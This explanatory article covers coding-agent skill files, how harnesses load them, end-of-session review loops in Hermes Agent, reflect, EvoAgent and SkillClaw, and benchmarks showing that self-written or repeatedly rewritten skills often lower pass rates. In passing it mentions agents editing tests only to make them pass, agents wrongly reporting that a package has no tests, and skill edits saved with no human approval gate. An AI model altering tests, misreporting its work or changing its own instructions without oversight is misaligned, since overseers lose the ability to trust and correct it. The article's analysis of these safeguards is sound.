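# Agent skill libraries and end-of-session self-review: what they do and whether they amount to self-improvement

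## Coding agents and the skills they load

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work by acting on a computer. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Earlier coding assistants only suggested text for a programmer to accept or paste in. Many coding agents can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, each for one kind of task. Some agents write and revise these instructions themselves, often after finishing a piece of work, and use the revised text in later work. Some developers call this self-improvement. Whether the name fits depends partly on mechanical details, such as when an agent reads a skill and how much of the agent stays fixed while the text changes.

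### Model, harness and session

A coding agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training and which stay the same while the agent works. A model alone cannot open a file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, provides functions called tools that read a file, run a command or search the web. The harness also assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes it as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* makes much the same division. The agent consists of the model, the harness and the files they load, so two agents built on the same model can behave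 quite differently.

A coding agent works in a loop, and the model receives the result of each action before it picks the next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

At each step, the model can process only the text that fits in its context window, whose size is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window holds the conversation, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any instructions the harness has added. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces older material with a summary, which can leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

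A session is one continuous stretch of such work. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session to disk, and a user can reopen an old session, but a new one starts with a fresh context window that does not include the old conversation.

Suppose an agent working on a web project runs its tests for the first time and forty of them fail. After some false starts, the agent works out that the tests need a database that isn't running. It finds the command to start the database, and the failures disappear. This discovery doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new session the next morning the agent sees the same forty failures and has to work out the cause again. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that an agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times approaches the next instance as if it were new. For the agent to use the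 lesson in later sessions, someone has to write it to a file, and the harness has to put that file into the model's context at the right moment.

### What a skill is

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, describes a skill as a folder that contains at least a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields written in a plain-text notation called YAML. Two fields are required. The `name` can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should state what the skill does and when to use it. Below the frontmatter is the body, which contains the instructions and has no required format. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates.

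The lesson about the database could become the following skill, an invented one, in a folder called `run-tests`:

```
---
name: run-tests
description: Runs this project's test suite and reports failures.
  Use when asked to run tests, check a change or fix a failing test.
---

# Run the tests

1. Run `scripts/start-db.sh`. It starts the test database and
   waits until the database accepts connections.
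2. Run the tests for the package you changed:
   `npm test -- packages/<name>`.
3. If they pass, run the whole suite: `npm test`.
4. If a test fails, report the first error in full before
   editing any code.
5. Do not change a test only to make it pass.
```

The folder's only other file is the script `scripts/start-db.sh`. A person can read, correct or delete anything in the folder with an ordinary text editor.

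*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more abstractly, as a triple *S* = (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main instruction document, *R* is a set of supporting resources and *C* is the conditions under which the skill applies. `run-tests` fits this definition closely, since its body is *M*, its single script is in *R* and its description serves as *C*.

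Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four parts, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. The policy *π* maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. *T* determines when the skill is finished, and *R* is an interface with a name, parameters and return values, through which other software can call the skill. The SKILL.md format is looser. It has no required field for a stopping condition or parameters, and `run-tests` only implies that the job is over when the whole suite passes. The model has to judge from prose whether the skill applies and whether it is done, and can get either wrong.

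### Progressive disclosure

An agent may have dozens of skills installed but need only one, or none, for a given task. Loading the full text of every skill at the start would fill the context window with irrelevant text, so harnesses load skills in stages. Anthropic named this design progressive disclosure in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025).

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of each installed skill into the model's context. The specification estimates about 100 tokens per skill.
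2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the full body of that SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines.
3. While following the body, the agent opens or runs other files in the folder as it needs them.

An agent with fifty skills loads about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions at startup, based on the specification's figures. Loading all fifty bodies at the recommended maximum length would take 250,000 tokens, which is more than some models' context windows can hold.

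In the running example, a user asks the agent to check a change to the login page. The context so far contains only the two frontmatter fields of `run-tests`. Because the description mentions checking a change, the model requests the skill, and the harness returns the five steps. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) examined this mechanism closely and found that it only inserts instructions into the main conversation, without a separate process or a second agent. The agent then runs `start-db.sh`. It does not need to read the script first, so the code can stay out of the context window. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF files, which includes a Python program that lists the fields of a form. The agent runs the program without loading the program or the PDF into context, and it opens a separate file of form-filling instructions only when it has a form to fill in.

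A skill has no effect if the agent never loads it, which can happen when its description is poor or missing. If the description of `run-tests` read "Helps with the database", a request to check the login page would probably not match it. If the frontmatter contains a YAML error, Anthropic explains, Claude Code still loads the body when a user calls the skill by name, but the model has no description to match against. Claude Code also limits the whole list of names and descriptions to 1% of the context window by default, which on a 200,000-token window leaves room for about twenty descriptions of 100 tokens. When the list exceeds that limit, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. A new skill has no record of use, so in a large library it may be among the first to lose its description.

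Once Claude Code loads a skill, the skill's body stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and the harness does not reread the file on later turns. An edit to `SKILL.md` therefore takes effect only when an agent next loads the skill, usually in a later session. Even with a skill loaded, the model may choose a different approach, because the skill is only part of the text in its context window.

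### How skills differ from instructions, memory, tools and weights

Several other things also shape what an agent does, and each could hold some part of what the agent knows about testing this project.

| | Example from the test project | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge of how test suites work | Always present; only training changes them |
| Standing instructions | "Run the tests before committing" | Start of every session |
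| Memory file | "The API tests need a local database" | Index at the start, details on demand |
| Skill | The five steps of `run-tests` | Name and description at the start, body on use |
| Tool | The function that runs a shell command | Available for the model to call |

The difference between skills and weights matters most for any claim about self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues distinguish knowledge a model absorbs into its parameters before deployment from knowledge an agent obtains while running, and they put skills in the second group. Editing `run-tests` changes what the model reads but not the model itself. The same holds for Hermes Agent, which its developer, Nous Research, advertises as self-improving. Morishige (2026), in *I tried reading Hermes Agent's self-improving from the code*, found that the agent grows mainly by adding to its collection of skills, with no change to the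 weights.

Standing instructions are files that the harness loads in every session, whatever the task. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, and other coding agents use `AGENTS.md`, which Claude Code can now read too. Because each line takes up context in every session, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises keeping the file under 200 lines and reserving it for facts the agent should always have in context, such as build commands and team conventions. A thirty-line procedure belongs in a skill. For example, the rule that the agent must run the tests before committing belongs in `CLAUDE.md`, while the steps for running them belong in the `run-tests` skill.

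Memory files are harder to tell apart from skills, because an agent may write both and open parts of both on demand. In Claude Code, the agent keeps notes on the user's corrections and preferences and on the state of the project, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of each session. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two by content, with memory of events and facts recording what happened or what is true, and a skill recording how to act. The two can still overlap, as in Anthropic's example of remembering that a project's API tests require a local Redis database. The `run-tests` skill contains the same lesson, along with the procedure. An agent that read only the note would know why the tests failed but would still have to find the command.

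A tool is something the agent can do, and a skill is advice on when and how to do it. The shell tool can run `npm test` without the `run-tests` skill, but the skill adds the order of the steps and what to do after a failure. A skill can also contain a script, which behaves much like a small tool. The harness can also run its own code at fixed events, through what Claude Code calls hooks. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* treats an instruction in a skill as a request and a blocking hook as enforcement. Step 5 of `run-tests`, which forbids changing a test only to make it pass, is a request. A hook that rejected every edit to the test files would prevent such changes even if the model didn't follow the instruction, but it would also block legitimate edits.

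A user's formatting preference can fit more than one of these categories. Suppose the user wants test failures in a table, with the file name first. Anthropic suggests several places to store such preferences, including the agent's memory, a personal instruction file and an "output style" that applies to every response. Morishige reports that Hermes Agent keeps preferences and communication style in a file called `USER.md`, but in a demonstration by the chip company NVIDIA, the agent saved the agreed format of a GitHub issue digest as a skill. The better place depends on when the preference applies. If the user wants tables everywhere, the preference has to be in the context of every session, and a skill's body would usually not be loaded when it was needed. If the table matters only for test results, it fits as another step in `run-tests`. However, teams often share a project's skills through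 version control, so one person's preference for tables would then affect everyone who loads the skill.

### From code libraries to a shared format

Stored procedures are an old idea in artificial intelligence. Jiang and colleagues trace it to ACT-R and Soar, models of human cognition that formally included procedural memory decades ago, and to reinforcement learning research on reusable sequences of actions. Language-model agents began building such stores in 2023, when Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved its successful programs in a code library. A SKILL.md file instead consists mainly of written instructions, with code optional, which suits tasks that depend partly on judgment.

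Anthropic introduced its skill format on October 16, 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who had reverse-engineered the feature and described it the Friday before, wrote about it that day in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*. On December 18, Anthropic published the format as an open standard so that other companies' agents could read the same skill folders. In *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) found the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified.

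The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* noted that OpenAI had already adopted skills. Imprint's engineering team also added them to its in-house agent, and *Building an internal agent*, which describes that work, says progressive disclosure makes better use of a limited context window. Morishige found that by June 2026, Hermes Agent's default list of sources included skill collections from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA.

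The standard defines the skill files but much less of what a harness does with them. Claude Code adds its own controls over who may invoke a skill, and Hermes Agent adds a field that hides a skill outside certain environments. Support for one optional field in the standard, a list of pre-approved tools, may also vary, according to the specification. One agent can therefore overlook a `run-tests` folder that another loads readily.

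In its launch text, Anthropic also said it hoped agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". Hermes Agent already has a tool for the first two, which lets it create, update and delete skills in its own library.

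## How a review at the end of a session works

Hermes Agent has a tool for editing skill files, but something has to start the edit, supply evidence for it and choose what to change. A review loop, in which an agent examines past work and edits its skills, does this in six steps. Systems differ a good deal in how they carry out each step and in whether anyone checks the edit.

### Six steps

1. A trigger starts the review. It can be a user's command, the end of a task, a count of the agent's actions or a clock.
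2. The reviewing agent reads a record of the work. This may be a full transcript with every command and its output, a shortened digest, or transcripts from many users.
3. The agent diagnoses what went wrong, or what went well enough to keep. Its evidence may include a failed test or a user's correction, or only its own opinion of the transcript.
4. It drafts an edit. It can patch a few lines, rewrite a skill, add a reference file, create a new skill or leave the library alone.
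5. The draft goes through a gate, such as a person's approval, a scan for dangerous content or a trial run. Some loops have no gate.
6. The new text takes effect when an agent next loads the skill.

### One pass through the loop

The following session and the `run-tests` skill it uses are invented. A user asks the agent to fix a bug in the login page, which is in `packages/web`. The agent edits the page, loads `run-tests`, starts the database and follows step 2 of the skill by running `npm test -- packages/web`. The test runner finds no matching files, and the agent reports that the package has no tests. The user replies that the web tests are in `tests/web`. The agent runs `npm test -- tests/web`, sees two failures and fixes them.

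The user then asks for a review, which is the trigger. The record is the transcript, and it contains the skill's text, the first command, the runner's output and the user's reply. Because the agent ran exactly the command in step 2, the diagnosis is that the skill was wrong for this package. Step 2 currently reads:

```
2. Run the tests for the package you changed:
   `npm test -- packages/<name>`.
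```

The reviewing agent proposes two more lines:

```
2. Run the tests for the package you changed:
   `npm test -- packages/<name>`.
   For `packages/web`, run `npm test -- tests/web`;
   that package keeps its tests outside its own folder.
```

The user approves the change, as the process requires, and the agent saves the file. The next morning, in a new session about the sign-up page, the agent loads the revised skill and runs the right command on the first try.

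The same transcript could also lead to this edit:

```
2. Run the tests for the package you changed:
   `npm test -- tests/<name>`.
```

This shorter version turns one package's exception into a rule for all of them. Nothing in the transcript contradicts it, because the session touched only `packages/web`. If the tests for `packages/api` are in that package's own folder, the next agent to work on the API will look in `tests/api`, find nothing and perhaps report that there are no tests. An agent following the old skill would have run them. A trial on another package or a reviewer who knows the project would expose the mistake, but repeating the login-page task would not, because both edits lead to the same command there.

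### The loop as an update to a library

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, writes one pass through such a loop as a change from one state of the library to the next:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*u*ₜ(*τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ), *L*ₜ)

- *L*ₜ is the library at time *t*. It consists of the skills and of metadata such as use counts and links between skills. *L*ₜ₊₁ is the library after the update.
- *τ*ₜ is the trigger.
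- *r*ₜ is the learning signal, meaning the information the system uses to choose an edit. It could be a test result, a user's correction or the model's own critique.
- *u*ₜ is the set of edits that the system chooses. Each edit pairs an operator with an instruction. The ten operators are add, refine, merge, split, prune, distill, abstract, compose, rewrite and rerank. Refining, for example, changes a skill's content but not its interface, while reranking changes how readily the system retrieves a skill and leaves the text alone.
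- Apply carries out the edits on the library.

Each edit produces a candidate skill, *S*′. The gate is an admission check, *ν*, that returns 1 if the candidate may enter the library and 0 if it may not. If *ν*(*S*′) = 0, the library keeps the old version. Li also adds a record of which version replaced which, since a system without one cannot reliably undo an edit.

In the login-page session, *τ*ₜ is the user's request for a review, *r*ₜ is the correction about `tests/web`, *u*ₜ contains a single refine edit, and *ν* is the user's approval. The correction established only that the old text was wrong. The good edit and the bad one both respond to it, so the notation keeps *r*ₜ and *ν* separate. A proposed edit need not be an improvement, and the admission check decides whether it changes the library. If the check accepts everything and the system keeps adding skills, the result is what Li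 calls "an unfiltered append-only store". If no trigger ever leads to an accepted edit, *L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ and the library is static.

### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent reviews its work during a session rather than waiting for the end. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a background copy of the agent does this about every ten agent turns. Descriptions of the code suggest that the harness counts rounds of tool use rather than messages. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents' skills can go wrong, describes a counter that starts a skill review when it reaches a set interval and resets after the review or after the agent edits a skill during ordinary work. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over a long series of tasks, the review follows a turn with ten or more rounds of tool use. A single long coding request can therefore trigger a skill review, but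 a long chat without tool calls may not.

The background copy runs separately and never modifies the active conversation. At first it replayed the whole conversation, which was expensive. Version 0.18.0, released on July 1, 2026, moved the review to an auxiliary model, gave that model a digest instead and made the frequency of reviews adaptive, according to the release notes reprinted in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.7.1* (2026). A digest costs less, but it may omit the exact command or error message needed for a diagnosis. *What the Agent Does While Idle*, by James' Growth Diary, describes an earlier version of the code, in which the reviewer could use only the memory and skill tools, for at most 16 rounds. It could therefore rewrite a test procedure but could not run the tests.

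Nous Research's *Skills System* lists the occasions for writing a skill: the agent worked out a procedure worth repeating, got past errors or dead ends, or was corrected by the user. The text should state a general rule with a brief reason, and leave out dates, issue numbers and the story of the incident. This helps keep skills short, but it also requires the model to generalise, often from a single case. The review prompt quoted in James' Growth Diary adds some pressure to edit, since it calls a pass that changes nothing "a missed learning opportunity, not a neutral outcome", though leaving the library alone may well be the right result after an uneventful session.

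When the reviewer finds something, it is supposed to patch a skill that the agent loaded in the conversation. If none fits, it looks for a broader existing skill, then considers adding a supporting file, and creates a new skill only as a last resort. It can patch any skill it learns from, including handwritten skills, skills bundled with the product and skills from an online hub. Users can "pin" a skill, but according to Nous Research, pinning prevents deletion, not edits. The version in *Practice Makes Unsafe* blocked changes to pinned or bundled skills. Once the review has edited a bundled or hub skill, Hermes treats it as locally modified and stops overwriting it with updates, so even a small automatic patch can keep the skill from receiving its author's later corrections.

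By default, Hermes saves these edits without asking, because the setting `skills.write_approval` is off. If a user turns it on, Hermes puts each edit in a pending folder for the user to read and approve or reject. A separate scanner for dangerous content is also off by default because, according to Nous Research, it too often flagged legitimate work that involved SSH keys or API keys. A third check warns about poor form, such as an overlong body, but never blocks an edit. None of the three runs the edited skill on a task, so they give the user no evidence that the edit improved the skill. An edit ledger does make it possible to undo a change later.

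The edit is saved to disk immediately. But if the user has set a skill to load automatically, Hermes reads it only at the start of a session, so an edit to that skill takes effect in the next session. Morishige found that the memory files work the same way.

The loop produces skills that agents later use. *MerchantBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online shop, tested Hermes Agent with eight models, three runs each. The agents created a shop skill in 17 of the 24 runs and later used 17 of the 18 skills they created. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one in every run and patched it between 7 and 15 times, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote none. Two DeepSeek models each reached 20 patches in a single run. Agents revised the rules in some skills using cited evidence but filled others with unstructured or duplicate notes, so a high patch count does not indicate quality. Frequent use does not show that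 skills help, either. In *Continual-ARC*, Hermes Agent loaded a skill on at least 174 of 175 repeat encounters with tasks at every effort setting, but keeping skills and memory neither measurably helped nor hurt.

### Loops that stop at a proposal

Other loops require a person to accept each edit. Agent Skills' *Reflect* contains a skill that a user runs by typing `/reflect`. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for a foreign-trade assistant in which agents can propose changes to skills but cannot make them.

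| Step | Hermes Agent, default settings | `reflect` | EvoAgent, public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Automatic, after about ten turns or tool rounds | User's command | Started on demand |
| Record | Digest of the conversation | Current conversation | History of completed sessions |
| Diagnosis | Looks for corrections, errors and new methods | Sorts findings by confidence | Reviewing agent reads the dialogue |
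| Edit | Writes to the skill | Shows old and new text | Stores a proposal |
| Gate | None that blocks | User's approval | User's confirmation |
| Effect | File changes at once | File changes after approval | File changes after confirmation |

The `reflect` skill tells the agent to scan the conversation for corrections, approvals, failures that someone fixed and new patterns. An explicit correction from the user counts as high confidence, a pattern that worked without explicit approval as medium, and an unconfirmed observation as low. For a high-confidence finding, the agent identifies the relevant skill, shows the proposed change and asks the user to approve, modify or skip it. If the user approves, the agent edits the file and commits the change to version control.

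These levels rate how clearly the user expressed a wish, not how well the edit captures it. In the skill's example, the user forbids emojis in code comments, and the high-confidence proposal is a rule against emojis in code generally, unless someone requests them. The rule is broader than the correction, much as `tests/<name>` was in the invented session. A user who sees the wording can narrow it. The first version, dated January 6, 2026, also outlined a planned automatic mode that would commit high-confidence findings at the end of a session and notify the user afterward, so the user couldn't narrow the wording first.

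EvoAgent enforces approval in software. Its skill tool lets agents only read skills and propose changes. The server checks and stores each proposal, and the user sees every file the proposal would write. When the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy, so the model cannot alter the text between display and saving. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the agent made the proposal, and it keeps one earlier version so the user can undo a change. In the first open-source release, only the front end enforced confirmation.

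Zhang and colleagues wrote 55 unit tests for this mechanism, and all of them pass. The tests check that an unconfirmed proposal stays out of the library and that undo restores the old text, but not whether the approved skills help anyone. The public release doesn't yet collect that information from use. Each skill's success rate starts at 100% and stays there even if the skill always fails, because the outcome data needed to update it come from private business systems.

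### During the work, after it or overnight

Some projects make the review part of the task. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source software projects, does this for agents that contribute to one of its repositories. Its *Skill Improvement Mandate* requires an agent to put any skill update in the same pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) as the work, so code reviewers see the new instruction beside the change that prompted it. The mandate calls for a lesson from every session, which could encourage filler, but it excludes one-off notes, obvious advice and temporary conditions such as a queued build.

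An agent that edits a skill early in a session can miss information that comes later. If the agent in the login-page session had updated `run-tests` right after its first test run, it might have recorded that `packages/web` has no tests, because the user had not yet corrected it. A review at the end of the session can include that correction, along with the two failures and their repair.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) places the review between tasks. The agent sees a task and an index of skills, does the work, receives a score and comments from an automated judge, and then updates the library before the next task arrives. A lesson, whether useful or bad, can therefore affect the agent's work within minutes.

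Waiting longer before a review lets a system collect more evidence. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools sessions from many users and reviews them at night. It records each user's prompts, the agent's actions and their results, and the final answers, then groups the sessions by the skill the agent used. A reviewing agent reads successful and failed sessions together, using the successes to decide what to preserve in the skill and the failures to decide what to correct. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or make no edit if there is too little evidence. It also checks sessions that used no skill for procedures missing from the library.

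Before an edit reaches anyone, the system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, in the same environment, and a model compares the results. Accepted edits go to all users the next morning. Until then, other people can keep hitting a fault that the first user has already found a way around. The method also requires collecting users' transcripts in one place, and each nightly trial uses as much compute as doing the tasks again.

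Ma and colleagues simulated six days of use by eight users, with Qwen3-Max as the model. Scores rose in all four task categories they reported, including from 54.0% to 60.3% in social interaction and from 11.6% to 21.8% in creative work. In those two categories, most candidate edits after the first night failed the trial. In a smaller test with three custom requests, one round of edits raised the score on a report-saving task from 28.3% to 100% by supplying details the agent had lacked, such as the output path. The score on a task that involved interpreting deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. The experiments did not include a version that learned from one user alone, so they do not separate the benefit of pooling across users from the benefit of reviewing and testing.

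Hermes Agent's curator, a maintenance process separate from its frequent reviews, runs weekly and by default only archives unused skills. A week of use counts is enough to identify a neglected skill but not to work out why a test failed.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The login-page session was easy to diagnose because the agent followed the skill exactly. The same failure could have had other causes, each requiring a different response.

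If the agent had guessed the command without loading `run-tests`, the five steps in the skill's body would not have affected the result, though its description might need work. Conduction, which develops the agent product Hermiq, builds this distinction into its own loop. In its *Skill learnings and self-improvement*, a skill that the agent installed but did not load gets "no credit and no blame".

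Suppose the skill already contained the two lines about `tests/web`, and the agent loaded it but ran the wrong command anyway. Repeating the instruction would make the skill longer without correcting an error in it. Clearer wording or a hook that blocks the wrong command might help. A reviewer that saw only the user's complaint could not tell this case from one in which the skill was faulty.

A third possibility is that the failure happened by chance. The agent may run the right command and see a test fail because the database was slow to respond, and the same test may pass a minute later. A model can also take different actions on two attempts at the same task. Editing the skill after one such failure would add a fix for a fault the skill does not have.

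A reviewer can separate these causes only as far as the record allows. Ma and colleagues keep the whole sequence of actions and results because many failures come from a wrong argument, a missing check or steps in the wrong order, which may not appear in the final answer. The sequence shows whether the agent loaded the skill and followed its steps, but not what would have happened if the skill's text had been different.

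Grouping sessions by skill gives a partial answer. If one version of `run-tests` works for ten users and fails for two, the reviewer can look for what those two have in common, perhaps a different operating system. Ma and colleagues call this a natural ablation. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher removes a component and measures the difference. Here every session used the skill, so the comparison can show where the skill fails but not whether the agent would have done better without it.

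Comparing sessions that used a piece of advice with sessions that did not can also mislead. At low effort in *Continual-ARC*, Hermes Agent retrieved something that named the current task on 46 of the 175 repeat encounters. It solved 52% of those, against 81% of the other 129. The notes may have hurt its performance, but the agent may also have written them mostly about tasks it had already found difficult. A fair test would give the agent the same tasks with and without the notes.

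Even a fair test of a revised skill needs to be repeated. Suppose the old version succeeds 80% of the time and the new version 90%, and the system runs each once on the same task, with independent results. The two runs will have the same outcome 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The new version will win 18% of the time and the old version 8%. When the outcomes differ, the worse version therefore wins about 31% of the time (8/26).

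Variation of this kind may account for part of the gain in Ma and colleagues' simulation. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% on day 4, and the safety score rose from 24% to 32% on day 5. For the night before each rise, the logs list only a retest of existing skills and no new skill text. Edits from earlier nights may have helped, but the same safety skills had scored 24% the day before. Running each version several times on the same tasks would show how much the scores vary when the text stays the same.

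## What happens when an agent writes or rewrites skills without feedback

Researchers have tested agents on the same tasks with different skill texts, including skills that agents wrote for themselves and expert skills that a model rewrote many times. When the writer had no test results or corrections to work from, the self-written skills mostly did not help, and rewriting made the expert skills worse.

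### The value of a skill

The value of a skill is the change in an agent's pass rate when only the skill changes. For a new version *S*′ and an old version *S*:

*V*(*S*′, *S*) = *P*(*m*, *h*, *Q*, *S*′) − *P*(*m*, *h*, *Q*, *S*)

- *P* is the pass rate, the share of runs that end in a correct result.
- *m* is the model, *h* the harness and *Q* the set of tasks. All three are the same in both terms.
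- *S* can be empty, in which case *V* compares the new skill with having none.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 bug fixes in the invented web project. It completes 8 without `run-tests`, 13 with the original skill and 11 with a version that a model has rewritten. Compared with no skill, the original is worth 13/20 − 8/20, or 25 percentage points, and the rewrite is worth 15. Compared with the original, the rewrite is worth −10 points. A team that tested the rewrite only against having no skill would approve it and end up with a worse agent than before. (With only 20 tasks, a gap of two could also be chance.)

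The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for any claim that an agent has improved. It calls for comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy, under matched conditions, on tasks that were not used in the update.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with fixed data. When the agent finishes, a script rather than a model checks its output, and the run passes only if every check succeeds.

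In the main comparison, 18 combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times without skills and three times with curated ones. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, the agent uses river flow records to find stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the curated skill, which gave the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the exact function calls, 68.5% passed. On 13 of the 87 tasks, however, curated skills lowered the pass rate, in some cases because they led the agent to use a heavier method than the task required. The curated skills were also better than public skills in general, scoring 10.1 against 6.2 on the benchmark's own 12-point quality scale.

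Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could replace the curated skills with their own. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for that type of work. It had Anthropic's official skill for writing skills and was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task with the new skills installed. They ran this condition on three configurations.

| Pass rate (change from no skill, in points) | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |
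|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 36.0% | 46.8% | 43.0% |
| Self-generated skills | 24.5% (−11.5) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Curated skills | 60.8% (+24.8) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 61.2% (+18.2) |

To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of transcripts, mostly from tasks with extreme gaps between conditions, and identified three causes. The most common was that agents never opened the skills. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent did not list, read or mention them.

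Writing the skill could also take time away from the task. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared one trial. When the task was to convert a 3D model, the first agent produced a correct file while exploring, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while that agent was still saving its skill, before the second agent had produced anything.

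The last cause was confident mistakes. For a task to compute the mass of a scanned object, the self-generated skill stated as fact that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens this example. Another case doesn't have this problem. A self-generated skill for measuring vital signs by radar left out a cross-check that was in the curated skill, and its limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output.

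These causes do not fully explain the deficit. An unopened skill should leave the pass rate roughly unchanged, yet Codex and Gemini CLI, where unopened skills were common in the audit, had the largest drops. Missing runs do not explain this either, because no configuration lacked more than 8 of its 261 runs, which could change its pass rate by at most about 3 points. The results show that this way of producing skills did not work, but they are a poor measure of the quality of the skills' text.

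An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a much smaller deficit. The same agent wrote down a procedure and then solved the task. Across five configurations with older models, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average, with changes ranging from −5.6 to +1.4 points. Curated skills added 16.2 points across seven configurations. The change in procedure may explain much of the difference between the two deficits, though the models and tasks also changed. In both versions, self-generated skills fell far short of curated ones.

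Two other experiments largely avoid the problem of unopened skills. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-management tasks, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of episodes (excluding one model), but accuracy rarely improved. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) put model-written skills directly into the prompt for 56 data-science tasks. Across nine model configurations, the skills did not significantly beat the task description alone, and a control text of the same length did about as well as the skills.

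*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), by contrast, reports that on tasks for which agents managed to create a skill, they did better with it than without it. One such skill, for building financial formulas in spreadsheets, raised the score on its task from 20% to 100%. It named the right software library and added a step that recomputed the results from the source data. Codex created skills for only some of the 75 tasks, which held down its score on the full set. Agents can therefore sometimes write useful skills, but the average result depends heavily on the tasks and on how the agents produce the skills.

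### Thirty rewrites of an expert's skill

A review loop more often edits an existing skill than writes one from scratch. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) isolated the effect of rewriting. The researchers gave a model an expert's skill and a one-sentence topic and asked it to identify problems and improve the skill. The model saw no task, no record of a run and no judgment of its work. They then gave it each new version with the same request, for thirty rounds. Only the main document changed, while scripts and reference files stayed the same.

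Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Xiaomi and Alibaba went through this procedure. Each then used the skills it had rewritten on three benchmarks, so the results could reflect any benefit from having text in its own style. On SkillsBench, the agent worked through each of the 87 tasks with one skill available. On LogicBench (760 reasoning questions, 19 skills) and MedCalc-Bench (1,100 medical calculations, 55 skills), the model read the skill in its prompt and answered in a single step.

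The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. After thirty rewrites, all six agents did worse than with the original skills, by between 10.3 and 23.0 points. Thirty rounds of requested improvements also removed all the benefit of the expert-written skills on LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench. Accuracy on LogicBench fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% achieved without a skill.

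The individual SkillsBench figures are noisy because each agent ran each task only once per version. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points after its first rewrite, a difference of two tasks. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the test for two models. GPT-5.6-Luna ran every task at least sixteen times with the original skill and sixteen with the final version. Its pass rate was lower with the rewritten skill in all sixteen full evaluations, but the average loss was 13.2 points, compared with 23.0 in the single run. Using the repeated figure would reduce the average loss across the six models from 14.6 points to about 13. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the mean loss over four full evaluations was 12.6 points, the same as in the single run.

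Even with sixteen attempts per task, GPT-5.6-Luna did worse with the rewritten skills. It solved 63.2% of the tasks at least once, compared with 75.3% with the original skills.

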